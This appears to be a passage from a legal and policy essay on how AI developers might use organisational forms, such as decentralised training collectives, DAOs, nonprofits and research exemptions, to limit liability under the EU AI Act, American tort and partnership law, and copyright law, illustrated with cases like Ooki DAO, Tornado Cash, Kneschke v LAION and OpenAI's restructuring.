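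Some researchers think the exemptions are too narrow. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns that academics who publish their models cannot count on a free licence to keep them outside the Act, because high-risk systems get no exemption and general-purpose models get only a partial one. Open models let small companies compete without paying a large laboratory for access, and let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. These benefits are largest for models of moderate ability, which are the ones the exemptions cover.

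Evidence of how developers behave is only beginning to appear. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than 4 million description pages, a million discussions and 73 million records of changes on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models. Only about 1,500 of these genuinely mentioned the AI Act. On the description pages, developers mostly stated who was responsible for complying rather than how they complied. Some assigned the responsibility to whoever used the model, and others said the Act did not apply because their model was not general-purpose.

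This resembles Uber's practice of writing its preferred legal role into its contracts, and it should carry as little weight, because the provider is whoever meets the Act's definition, regardless of what a developer writes on a description page. But the study does not show that these developers were trying to escape the rules, and it does not identify anyone who reorganised to claim an exemption. Many models on the platform are small and may fall outside the rules, and a developer can comply without mentioning the Act.

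Regulators have so far done little to test such claims. The AI Office has worked mainly through technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. Many small developers may have a simpler problem than open-washing, which is that they publish models without a licence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite a finding that only 37.8 per cent of models on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form. A developer that publishes a model with no licence does not qualify for the exemption, even if it meant to share the model freely.

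## Collectives without a company

If several hundred people train a model together over the internet, under pseudonyms and without forming a company, a victim might find no organisation to sue, and a regulator might find none to license. By contrast, a developer that publishes its weights still exists afterwards, and a victim can sue it.

People have good reasons to train models collectively besides avoiding lawsuits. Few universities or hobbyists can afford to train a large model alone. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) adds that collectives could offset the power of a few large companies, and could learn from private data that its owners would never hand over. The paper also distinguishes two practices that are often confused. In distributed training, one organisation spreads the work over several distant data centres, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised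 training, a community supplies the computers and nobody coordinates them centrally. Only decentralised training could leave a claimant without a defendant, and no project had fully decentralised its training by July 2025.

### Volunteers with borrowed computers

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. They had no legal entity, yet they released a model with 6 billion parameters in 2021 and another with 20 billion in 2022. Google lent them computers for the smaller model, and the cloud company CoreWeave did the same for the larger one. In 2023 they set up a nonprofit institute, with donations from several AI companies, so that people could work on the research full time.

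BigScience was much larger. More than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries joined this year-long workshop, which published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, in 2022. BigScience was never a company, but the company Hugging Face coordinated it, and French public research bodies provided a supercomputer near Paris. Someone harmed by BLOOM could easily have found a solvent organisation to sue, but it is much less clear that Hugging Face would have been liable for a volunteer's mistake.

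Both groups needed access to a large computer, and its owner had to know who they were. Newer projects try to do without such a computer by pooling many people's machines.

### Who runs the newer projects

Computers that train a model together normally exchange results after every step, which involves far too much data for an ordinary internet connection. Newer methods let each machine work alone for a while and then send a compressed update. INTELLECT-1's machines exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes during training. The table shows four such projects. The venture funding dates from mid-2025, and the last row is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, as in the earlier example of the Canadian start-up.

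| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 8.6 billion |
| Company at the centre | Prime Intellect | Nous Research | Covenant AI | Pluralis Research |
| Known funding | $20 million in venture capital | $50 million in venture capital | Tokens from a blockchain network | $7.6 million in venture capital |
| Who could join | Approved participants | Approved participants | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone whom the admission software accepted |
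| Training operations | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^22 |

Prime Intellect and Nous Research approved their participants in advance, so a court could probably get the names from them. Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, was open to strangers and had more than 70 independent contributors, according to Unchained's *Covenant AI Calls Bittensor Decentralization Theatre, Exits Network as TAO Falls 15%*. But each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy. Anyone who rented them would usually have left a name and payment details with a cloud company.

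Covenant AI also made the important decisions. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how software called a validator scored the contributors' updates and selected which to use in each round. When fewer people took part than expected, the team changed the training schedule to reach its target. It adjusted another setting when progress stalled, and did the final round of training outside the network.

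Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays contributors in its own token, may also have been centrally controlled. Covenant AI, a company that had used the network, left it in April 2026. Its founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the three-person group in charge of upgrades and had cut off Covenant's token payments. Dare called the arrangement "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* reports that Steeves denied he could suspend those payments. A claimant could use these statements to help decide whom to sue, since each side has publicly described the other's role.

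Pluralis went furthest in dividing up the model itself. In its 40-day run, 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, each held only one part of the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) states that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". Yet new machines had to join through a single gatekeeper, the "Authorizer", and Pluralis ran the services that monitored the training and saved copies of its progress. Those copies presumably covered every part of the model, which would have given Pluralis access to the full weights.

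All four projects therefore have a company that a court or regulator could start with. This fits the third premise of the argument for arbitrage, that the activity must survive the change of form. Kryś and colleagues estimated that six start-ups in the field had raised about $145 million by mid-2025, and such investors want shares in a company.

### Suing a DAO

Courts have more experience with leaderless groups in cryptocurrency. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, pools money and makes decisions through blockchain software, often without registering as a company. Members usually vote with tokens they can buy and sell.

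One DAO was created in an open attempt at organisational arbitrage. A company called bZeroX ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 it transferred control of the software to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO, which continued the same business and collected the same kind of fees. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, alleged that the founders expected the change to put the software beyond the reach of regulators. Its complaint quoted one founder as telling the community that, once the founders had given everything away, they would be unable to do anything when regulators asked them to comply.

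The CFTC sued the DAO itself in 2022. Because the DAO had no address, the CFTC delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. The judge later told the CFTC to also serve the two founders, because they held tokens. Several crypto groups objected, but the court found that the DAO had received proper notice, as Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence* recounts.

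No one appeared for Ooki DAO, and the CFTC won by default in June 2023. The Commodity Exchange Act applies to any "person", which it defines to include associations. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and so a person under the Act. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the DAO and its web hosts to take down its site. In an earlier administrative order, the CFTC had found the founders liable, as members, for debts arising from the DAO's violations, according to a CFTC statement (2023).

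This is a weaker precedent than the CFTC's description of a "sweeping victory" suggests. It was a default judgment, so the court assumed that the CFTC's facts were true, and no defendant disputed them. The order could close the website, but the software ran on a blockchain that the judge could not switch off. Still, the founders had changed the legal form to escape the regulator, and they failed. The regulator fined the new organisation and held them responsible for it.

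### Partners by accident

The Ooki judgment concerned a regulator's penalty, but injured people can seek damages through partnership law. In California, as in most American states, two or more people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners are partners, even if they never meant to be and have no written agreement or registration. Partners are jointly and severally liable for the partnership's debts, including damages for harm that one of them causes in the course of the business. A victim usually has to exhaust the partnership's assets first, but can then demand the whole remaining sum from any partner.

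Two federal judges in California have applied this rule to DAOs. *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023) concerned the same group as the Ooki case. Users sued for negligence after a hacker tricked one of its developers and stole about $55 million. The judge held that they had plausibly alleged a general partnership among holders of governance tokens, because holders could vote on the business and share its income. He let the claims continue against the founders and two investment firms that allegedly held tokens, but dismissed the claims against two companies that were not alleged to hold any.

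In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), a man who had lost money on Lido's tokens sued the DAO and four of its investors under securities law. Lido pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards and keeps a share. The judge rejected the idea that Lido was merely software, because people ran it and decided how to spend its money. He let the case proceed against three venture capital firms, including Andreessen Horowitz, that had allegedly taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against the fourth investor because the complaint described little more than an investment. A small token holder who never votes might therefore escape liability, although the reasoning in *Sarcuni* is less favourable to such holders.

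Neither decision held anyone liable. Both came early in the proceedings, when a judge asks only whether the claim would succeed if the alleged facts were true.

The rule can ruin a few members without doing much for victims. Suppose 200 people train a model together and sell access to it, and a court awards $50 million to people the model harmed. The group has no money of its own, and the victims can identify only three contributors, each of whom owns $2 million.

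- An equal division would cost each of the 200 contributors $250,000.
- Because each partner owes the whole sum, the victims can take everything the three own, ignoring any property that the law protects from creditors. They collect $6 million, or 12 per cent of the award.
- The three can ask the other 197 to repay part of this, but they cannot find them either.

If each contributor had instead put $10,000 into a company, limited liability would have capped each person's loss at that amount, and the victims would have received at most $2 million. Without a company, the contributors risk far greater losses, yet the victims still don't receive 88 per cent of their compensation.

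A contributor's incentives depend on how easily they can be identified. If all 200 contributors have $2 million and are equally likely to be among the three, each can expect to lose 3/200 × $2 million = $30,000, three times the cost of the company. In practice, someone who posts under a real name could lose everything, while someone who has hidden well can expect to lose almost nothing. Wealthy and well-known people have the most reason to avoid such a group or make it incorporate. If they avoid it, the remaining members would be hard to find and have few assets.

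Partnership law applies only to businesses run for profit. The EleutherAI volunteers, who gave their models away, would probably have counted as a nonprofit association, and California does not hold members of such an association liable merely for belonging to it. A victim would have to prove that a particular volunteer was careless. The EU's rules have a similar gap because they depend on commercial activity. Collectives that earn nothing are therefore the hardest to hold liable, although they also have the most trouble paying for chips.

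### Tornado Cash and software that nobody controls

Tornado Cash is software on the Ethereum blockchain that mixes different people's cryptocurrency to make it hard to trace. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change its core programs, which nobody could then alter or stop. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022 because North Korean hackers and others had used it to launder stolen money.

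A group of users challenged the sanctions, and a federal appeal court ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024). The Treasury had the power to block foreign "property", but the court held that programs nobody can alter or keep others from using are not anyone's property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Two of Tornado Cash's developers were still convicted. A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Despite the offence's name, prosecutors had dropped their argument that he needed to register, and instead argued that he had helped move money he knew came from crime. The jury could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy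 to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn his conviction, and in 2026 prosecutors sought a second trial on the other two charges.

Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeal court has upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated another mixer, Bitcoin Fog. The ruling does not settle the question in Storm's case, because Bitcoin Fog took custody of its users' money, whereas Storm's defence is that Tornado Cash never did, and because Sterlingov's appeal was decided on where the trial took place and how investigators had traced him.

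Published weights resemble the core programs of Tornado Cash, since no order to the developer can recall them. The case suggests that authorities may have no power over such software but can still prosecute the people involved with it. The comparison is limited, however, because Storm and his colleagues kept running a website through which people used the mixer and stood to profit from a related token, so the claim that nobody controlled the mixer was only partly true. Prosecutors also had evidence that the developers knew about particular crimes, whereas most people who contribute computing power to a language model would know of none.

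### A legal shell, and its price

Members of a DAO can avoid becoming accidental partners by adopting a recognised legal form. Wyoming has let DAOs register as limited liability companies since 2021. In 2024 it created a looser form, the decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. The association can own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name, and membership alone does not make a person liable for its debts.

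In return, the association needs at least 100 members and a common nonprofit purpose. It may run a business, but must spend the income on that purpose and cannot pay dividends. It may pay members reasonable compensation for their work, including voting. It also becomes a visible taxpayer. The members of Uniswap, one of the largest DAOs, voted in 2025 to adopt this form.

An AI collective could fit these rules fairly well, because it could treat the use of contributors' chips as a service and pay them for it. To promise them a share of any profits, it would need the older company form, which requires a public filing and an agent in Wyoming to receive legal papers.

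The shell gives victims a named defendant, so they no longer have to search for 200 strangers. But in the example they would lose their claim to the three contributors' $6 million, unless those three had been careless themselves. Wyoming does not require the association to hold any minimum capital or insurance, so it is judgment-proof if its treasury is empty.

### The coordinator as provider

When a collaborative or consortium has different people or organisations develop a general-purpose model and then places it on the market, the European Commission considers that the provider under the EU's AI Act is "usually the coordinator". Depending on the case, the provider may instead be the collective itself. The Act's definition of a provider supports this second option, because it covers any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", which does not obviously require registration.

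On this reading, Covenant AI would probably be the provider of Covenant-72B, and Nous Research the provider of Consilience, if they place the models on the EU market. Both models exceed the Commission's threshold of 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, though an open-source exemption might remove some of the provider's duties. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B fall below that threshold. All four are far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. Even Covenant-72B would have needed about 21 times as much computation to reach it.

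The guideline does not help if a collective has no coordinator. The Commission could call the collective an "other body" and fine it, but, like the CFTC, it would then have to collect money from a group with no bank account. The guideline also does not remove the need for a commercial activity. When the Commission chose reference models for its 10^23 threshold, it dropped several that academic groups or research nonprofits had trained purely for research, because it considered these models unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

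Applying the thresholds also requires knowing how much computation went into the model. One of the Commission's methods multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. This is awkward for a collective. During the training of Pluralis-8B, contributors' machines joined 669 times, left 607 times and differed in speed. The Commission's other method, which the table above uses, avoids this problem because it does not depend on who owned the machines. An estimate may be up to 30 per cent out.

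A group cannot lower the amount of computation counted by training copies of a model separately and then averaging their weights, because the Commission includes the computation used to train every copy. Splitting the work can only hide the total. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for dividing one training run among several cloud companies so that none of them notices a large job. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to splitting up bank deposits to keep each one below the amount a bank must report. A provider that hid the total this way would be unlawfully evading its duties under the AI Act, because the threshold applies to the whole model.

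Distributed training by such a group might be hard to detect, however. Cloud companies could look for clusters of machines that regularly exchange data, but they would have to share records with one another, and the group could disguise the pattern by exchanging updates less often. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that, if distributed training keeps scaling up, regulators could lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs within a decade.

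### A frontier model with no coordinator

To train a frontier model, a leaderless collective would first need far more computing power than decentralised runs have used so far. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest decentralised runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the frontier models of the time. The computation used in decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models, and would catch up in roughly five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because decentralised networks would have to attract an enormous number of chips. These networks also use chips less efficiently. A rough extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites could need six times as much computation as a centralised one to reach the same performance.

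A collective could enter the EU's strictest category long before it reached the frontier. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that speed, a network would pass the systemic-risk threshold for training compute in about seven weeks. The same volunteers would probably take longer to train a language model, which is a different kind of work, but they could still reach the threshold.

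The collective would also have to make the technical decisions that a company would otherwise make. Covenant AI changed its training settings partway through in response to problems it had not foreseen. A leaderless group would need to write software that made such decisions automatically, or let hundreds of pseudonymous members vote on them while expensive chips sat idle. It would also have to detect sabotage without a gatekeeper, perhaps by having contributors check one another's work with cryptographic proofs. Members would have to do all this without revealing their identities to a cloud company, a chip seller or the exchange where they sold their tokens.

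Finally, a collective has to pay for training, and the most developed proposal for doing so would make liability harder to escape. Avraham and colleagues want to make it impossible to extract the weights from the network, so that a model's value stays with the contributors who trained it. People could then use the model only through the contributors' machines. The contributors would be running a continuing service for profit, which is close to the definition of a partnership. Together they could also still shut the model down, which the developer of a published model cannot do.

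Some people want networks with no one in charge. After Covenant AI left Bittensor, Steeves predicted that the network would produce its first projects that "run headless". But somebody has to write the software before strangers can run it, and prosecutors may charge that person, as they charged the developers of Tornado Cash.

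## Nonprofits and research bodies

A nonprofit normally has a name, an address and directors, so victims can find it more easily than they can find a leaderless collective. It may earn money but must spend any surplus on its purpose rather than pay it out to owners. Founders usually choose this form for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, and no AI developer is known to have chosen it to escape them. But nonprofit or research status can cap the damages an organisation owes, exempt it from a statute, or let it copy material that a company would need permission to use.

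### Charitable immunity

American courts once refused to let injured people sue charities, mainly because donors had given their money for a good cause, not to pay damages. Most states abandoned this "charitable immunity" during the twentieth century, as insurance became common. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, did so in 1951. A few states still keep part of it.

| State | Protection | Main limits |
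|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | People who benefit from a charity's work cannot sue it for negligence | Strangers can sue, and so can victims of gross negligence |
| Massachusetts | A charity owes at most $20,000 for most claims | No cap if the activity was mainly commercial, even if it raised money for the charity |
| Texas | $500,000 per person and $1 million per event for bodily injury | The charity must carry that much insurance, and the cap does not cover reckless conduct |

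If a New Jersey charity's free medical chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a sedative, the patient is probably a beneficiary of the charity and so cannot sue it for negligence. If the patient then falls asleep while driving and hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can sue, because the charity was not serving him. The harms that worry legislators most, such as cyberattacks, would also fall largely on people the charity does not serve.

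The $20,000 Massachusetts cap also applies to claims by people with no connection to the charity. In Shavell's model, a charity that can owe only $20,000 takes as little care as a firm with $20,000 in assets. A precaution that cuts the probability of an accident from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent would save it only $160 in expected damages per claimant. A charity may still be careful for other reasons, including its mission and its donors.

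The cap also does not protect employees. In *Mullins v. Pine Manor College* (1983), a student who had been raped on campus won $175,000 from her college and the administrator responsible for security. The judge reduced the college's share to $20,000 but left the administrator liable for the full amount. An AI charity's head of safety could likewise be personally liable for the full damages, even if the charity's share were capped.

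Unpaid helpers get more protection. Under the federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, a volunteer for a nonprofit or public body is not liable for harm caused by ordinary carelessness in their duties. The Act does not cover gross negligence, recklessness, crimes or driving accidents, and it does not protect the organisation itself or anyone who receives more than $500 a year beyond expenses. EleutherAI's early volunteers might have qualified, but the staff of its later institute would not, and neither would someone who earned valuable tokens by lending chips to a training run.

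American state universities are better protected than any charity, because states are largely immune from suits for damages in federal court. In *Allen v. Cooper* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that this immunity extends to copyright claims. A state university could therefore train a model on pirated books and owe the authors no damages, though a court could order its officials to stop. A company that took over the model would not be immune for its own copying.

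### Statutes that leave nonprofits out

Several American data laws apply only to for-profit organisations. The California Consumer Privacy Act regulates a "business", which it defines as an entity organised or operated for the profit or financial benefit of its owners. Virginia's privacy law exempts nonprofits and universities outright, while Colorado's covers nonprofits. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can generally act only against corporations that work for their own profit or that of their members.

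A developer could try to use these gaps by putting its training data in a nonprofit and its sales in a company. California's privacy law limits this by also covering any entity that controls a covered business, or is controlled by one, if the two share a brand and the business shares consumers' personal information with the entity. The Supreme Court closed a similar gap in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). It held that the Federal Trade Commission could regulate a nonprofit association of dentists because the association gave its profit-making members substantial economic benefits, such as insurance and marketing.

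Laws on frontier models have narrower exemptions. California's has none for nonprofits. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 had no general exemption for nonprofits either. It excluded accredited colleges and universities, but only to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its rights in a frontier model, the recipient would legally become the developer, so a company could not have avoided its duties by having a university train the model and then buying it.

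The exemption for universities matters little in practice, because no university can afford to train a frontier model. It would matter if a consortium of universities pooled public money to train one, or if a company paid for the computing power.

### The AI Act's research exemption

The EU's AI Act exempts research regardless of who does it. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market or goes into service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The aim, according to Recital 25, is to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research.

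A company's laboratory can claim the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) of the EU AI Act, so a developer doesn't need to become a nonprofit to use them. A developer also gains little by moving early work to a university, because Article 2(8) already covers that work in the developer's own offices. Article 2(6) is useful mainly for a system that stays in use for years without going on sale.

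The words "sole purpose" limit the research exemption in Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act. According to *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a system that researchers build and use only in a laboratory is exempt, but a diagnostic system in routine patient care and a commercial tool that a laboratory buys for research are not. It is unclear whether the exemption covers a system that someone built for practical use and later reserved for research. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the exemption covers only some of the models that companies use internally. On that view, a developer could not rely on it for an unreleased model that both runs experiments and writes code for the developer's products.

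Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, argued before the Act was final that the exemption could become a means of regulatory arbitrage. According to Aalborg University's *The AI Act's Research Exemption* (2023), she thought the draft failed to recognise that research now often involves many disciplines and both public and private bodies. In outline, her argument was that EU law has no single definition of scientific research and the exemption does not clearly exclude commercial work, so a company and a university can describe a joint project as research and the company can benefit. Colonna considered it unfair to let organisations claim the exemption if they keep their results secret.

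Yew and colleagues build on her work and predict three further problems. Firms might publish research that only they have the hardware to use, hoard talented researchers in exempt laboratories, or ignore research data being improperly used in products. These remain predictions. The final text limits the benefit of the exemption, because whoever puts the model on the EU market becomes its provider and takes on the full duties. A company can keep the knowledge, staff and data from an exempt project, but it cannot sell the resulting model as exempt.

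*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices (2025)* raises the opposite concern, arguing that the Act's duties could reach many more research projects than AI scientists realise. For example, a university group that publishes a working system online may have gone beyond pure research. Both criticisms can be right, because a vague exemption favours organisations with lawyers. A large company may feel safe using it while a small academic group does not.

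### Stable Diffusion and "data laundering"

A nonprofit, a university and a company shared the work of making Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022.

1. LAION, a German nonprofit association, built a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images, each with a written description. *LAION Roars* reports that volunteers, among them the schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, assembled it for roughly $10,000.
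2. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, with a colleague from the company Runway, designed the model and trained it on part of this dataset.
3. Stability AI, a London company, helped to fund LAION and provided the computing power for the training, about 150,000 hours of work by advanced chips.
4. The researchers published the weights for free. Stability AI sold access to the model through its own website and raised $101 million from investors that October.

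The technologist Andy Baio argued that outsourcing data collection and training to non-commercial bodies "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability" (Nieman Lab, *What We're Reading*, 2022). He called this "a kind of data laundering" (quoted by onfocus). Baio acknowledged that it was unclear whether training on copyrighted works infringed copyright, but he thought infringement would be harder to prove if the data collection and training had happened in a non-commercial setting.

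LAION's volunteers had another motive, which was to give people outside large technology companies access to training data on that scale. The Munich researchers had also developed their method in an academic project before Stability AI paid for the large training run. Nobody has shown that the partners divided the work to avoid liability.

A second reply is that the law judges each copy separately. LAION's dataset contains links, not images, so anyone who trains a model on it has to download the images again and needs their own legal justification for doing so. The arrangement also did not keep Stability AI out of court. Artists in California and the photo agency Getty Images sued it in 2023, and a judge let the artists' main copyright claims proceed the following year. (Getty dropped its British claim over training for a reason unrelated to LAION, which was a lack of evidence that the training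 took place in Britain.)

Baio's charge is strongest when the researchers do all the copying and hand the company a finished model. The company may then have copied nothing, unless the model's weights contain copies of the works. Courts disagree about whether weights do. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a Munich court found in 2026 that the music generator Suno had memorised songs, which contradicts the English ruling in Getty's case.

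### Kneschke v LAION

The photographer Robert Kneschke found that LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website in 2021. The agency's terms prohibited automated access to the site. Kneschke sued for an order to stop the copying, so the case does not test whether LAION could pay damages.

EU copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to find patterns. Anyone, including a company, may use the general exception, but rightsholders can opt out of it. The other exception is for research organisations, and rightsholders cannot opt out of it (Taylor Wessing, 2024). Research status is therefore most useful when a rightsholder has opted out of the general exception.

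In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim under the research exception. It reasoned that building a dataset counts as research because it is a basic step towards later knowledge. It found LAION's purpose non-commercial because LAION gave the dataset away, even though companies could use it too. The judges doubted that the general exception would have protected LAION, since the agency had probably opted out validly. On this reasoning, a company that had downloaded the same photograph might have lost.

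To stop companies using research bodies as a front, the law denies the exception to a research organisation if a private company has decisive influence over it and also gets preferential access to its results. Kneschke pointed out that one of LAION's founders worked for Stability AI, but according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, the court did not regard this as evidence of decisive influence.

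The Hamburg Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* describes how the court set a high bar for finding that a company had decisive influence over LAION. Supplying computing power or paying $5,000 for access to data did not give a company control over LAION's research. LAION's members could work for Google or Stability AI as long as they did not use their position in the association to act for their employers.

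A company can fund a research body, lend it chips and employ its members, provided that it does not direct the research or receive the results before everyone else. A fully open dataset meets the second condition almost automatically, but competitors can use it too, so the arrangement is unattractive to a developer that wants an exclusive advantage.

But the appeal court also held that the general exception applied, because the agency had written its opt-out in ordinary language that machines could not reliably read in 2021. So LAION would have won even without its research status.

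The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge said that open questions of EU law would have to go to the EU's top court, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Preiss (2026) wrote in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* that the German court looked "poised" to make such a referral. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision.

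The research exception may soon matter less. In November 2026 Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the EU's top court, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he considered the questions about training inadmissible because he found nothing to suggest that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles, but he answered them anyway. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), he thinks the general exception usually permits training if the developer has lawful access to the works and does not take them from pirate sites. The court often follows such opinions but does not have to. If it follows this one, a company will need a research partner only for works whose owners have opted out.

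A Munich court took a stricter view in November 2025, in a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. It held that the general exception covers building a dataset but not training a model on it, according to Gesetze Bayern's summary (2025). The ruling is under appeal. If it stands, companies will have more reason to leave training to research bodies, though the court also held the operator of a model liable for infringing outputs that simple prompts produce.

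### Research that courts did not excuse

An academic setting can give little protection from liability under American patent law. The physicist John Madey owned two patents on laser equipment in his laboratory at Duke University. Duke went on using the equipment after he left, and he sued. Duke relied on an old defence for experimental use, and a trial judge accepted it. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), a federal appeal court reversed that decision, holding that the defence covers only use for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. The court reasoned that Duke's research served its business because it educated students and attracted grants, staff and prestige, and that whether the user makes a profit is not decisive.

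On that reasoning, almost no organised research qualifies for the defence. Yew and colleagues mention several other defendants whose activities brought in revenue and who failed with the same defence. This protects patent owners from sham research, but it also means a genuine university laboratory can owe damages for an ordinary experiment.

Japan's whaling programme relied on an exemption for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice examined whether the programme's design and the number of whales killed were reasonable in relation to its stated research aims. It found that they were not, noting among other things that the programme had produced few scientific papers, and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. Japan responded with a smaller research programme, then left the whaling convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. A regulator could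 similarly ask whether an AI laboratory has a research plan, whether the scale of its model fits that plan, and whether it has published anything.

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, lost a copyright case in 2024 although a federal appeal court accepted that its lending of scanned books was non-commercial. The copies served the same purpose as the publishers' own e-books and threatened their sales. American copyright law counts a nonprofit purpose in a defendant's favour, but the effect on the market can outweigh it.

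### Why OpenAI needed a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose backers pledged $1 billion, but it received about $130 million in donations. By 2019 its leaders had concluded they would need billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were unlikely to give, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year.

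Investors later wanted ordinary shares with no cap on returns. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, reserved the right to reduce its contribution to a $40 billion funding round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. That October, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares and kept the power to appoint the board. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors owned the rest.

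OpenAI moved towards a form with fewer legal privileges, the public benefit corporation, which pays damages like any other company. It lost little protection, because California gives charities no general immunity. Nothing suggests that liability influenced the decision. OpenAI received $130 million in gifts but raised $40 billion in a single funding round, and that difference is enough to explain the move.

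Leaving the nonprofit form can also be slow and expensive. A charity's assets must remain devoted to its purpose, and in California and Delaware the attorney general enforces this. In May 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, OpenAI abandoned a plan to end its nonprofit's control over the business. A developer that becomes a charity to escape a rule may therefore be unable to move its model back into a for-profit company when the rule changes.

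Nonprofit status is a poor way to avoid liability and licensing rules for anyone who wants to get rich from a frontier model. It could still work for a small laboratory funded by grants, or for a nonprofit that does one stage of the work while a company earns the money, as with Stable Diffusion.

### The open-source software steward

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, gives foundations that support free software some duties, but fewer than companies that sell products. Open-source groups had feared that the first draft would impose the same duties on both. A complete exemption would have left a gap, because many commercial products depend on this software. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

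The final law introduced the "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for developing particular free and open-source software intended for commercial use, and keeps that software viable. A typical steward is a foundation that hosts a widely used programming language. An informal group of volunteers cannot be a steward, because it is not a legal person.

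| | Volunteer contributor | Steward | Manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must have a cybersecurity policy | No | Yes | Yes, with full security requirements |
| Must cooperate with regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Must report exploited vulnerabilities | No | Yes, as far as it takes part in development | Yes |
| Must certify that the product conforms | No | No | Yes |
| Can face fines under the Act | No | No | Yes |

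A company that builds the foundation's software into a product it sells is the manufacturer of that product. It must check the free components it uses and is responsible for the security of the whole product, so the heaviest duties fall on the organisation that earns the money.

The AI Act has no steward category. A nonprofit that publishes a general-purpose model is either a provider or, if it has no commercial activity, arguably outside the provider's duties, much as non-commercial software falls outside EU product liability. A steward category for AI could require the nonprofit to keep a safety policy, report serious incidents and answer the AI Office's questions, which a small foundation could afford. Regulators would also have a named contact for models that otherwise have none.

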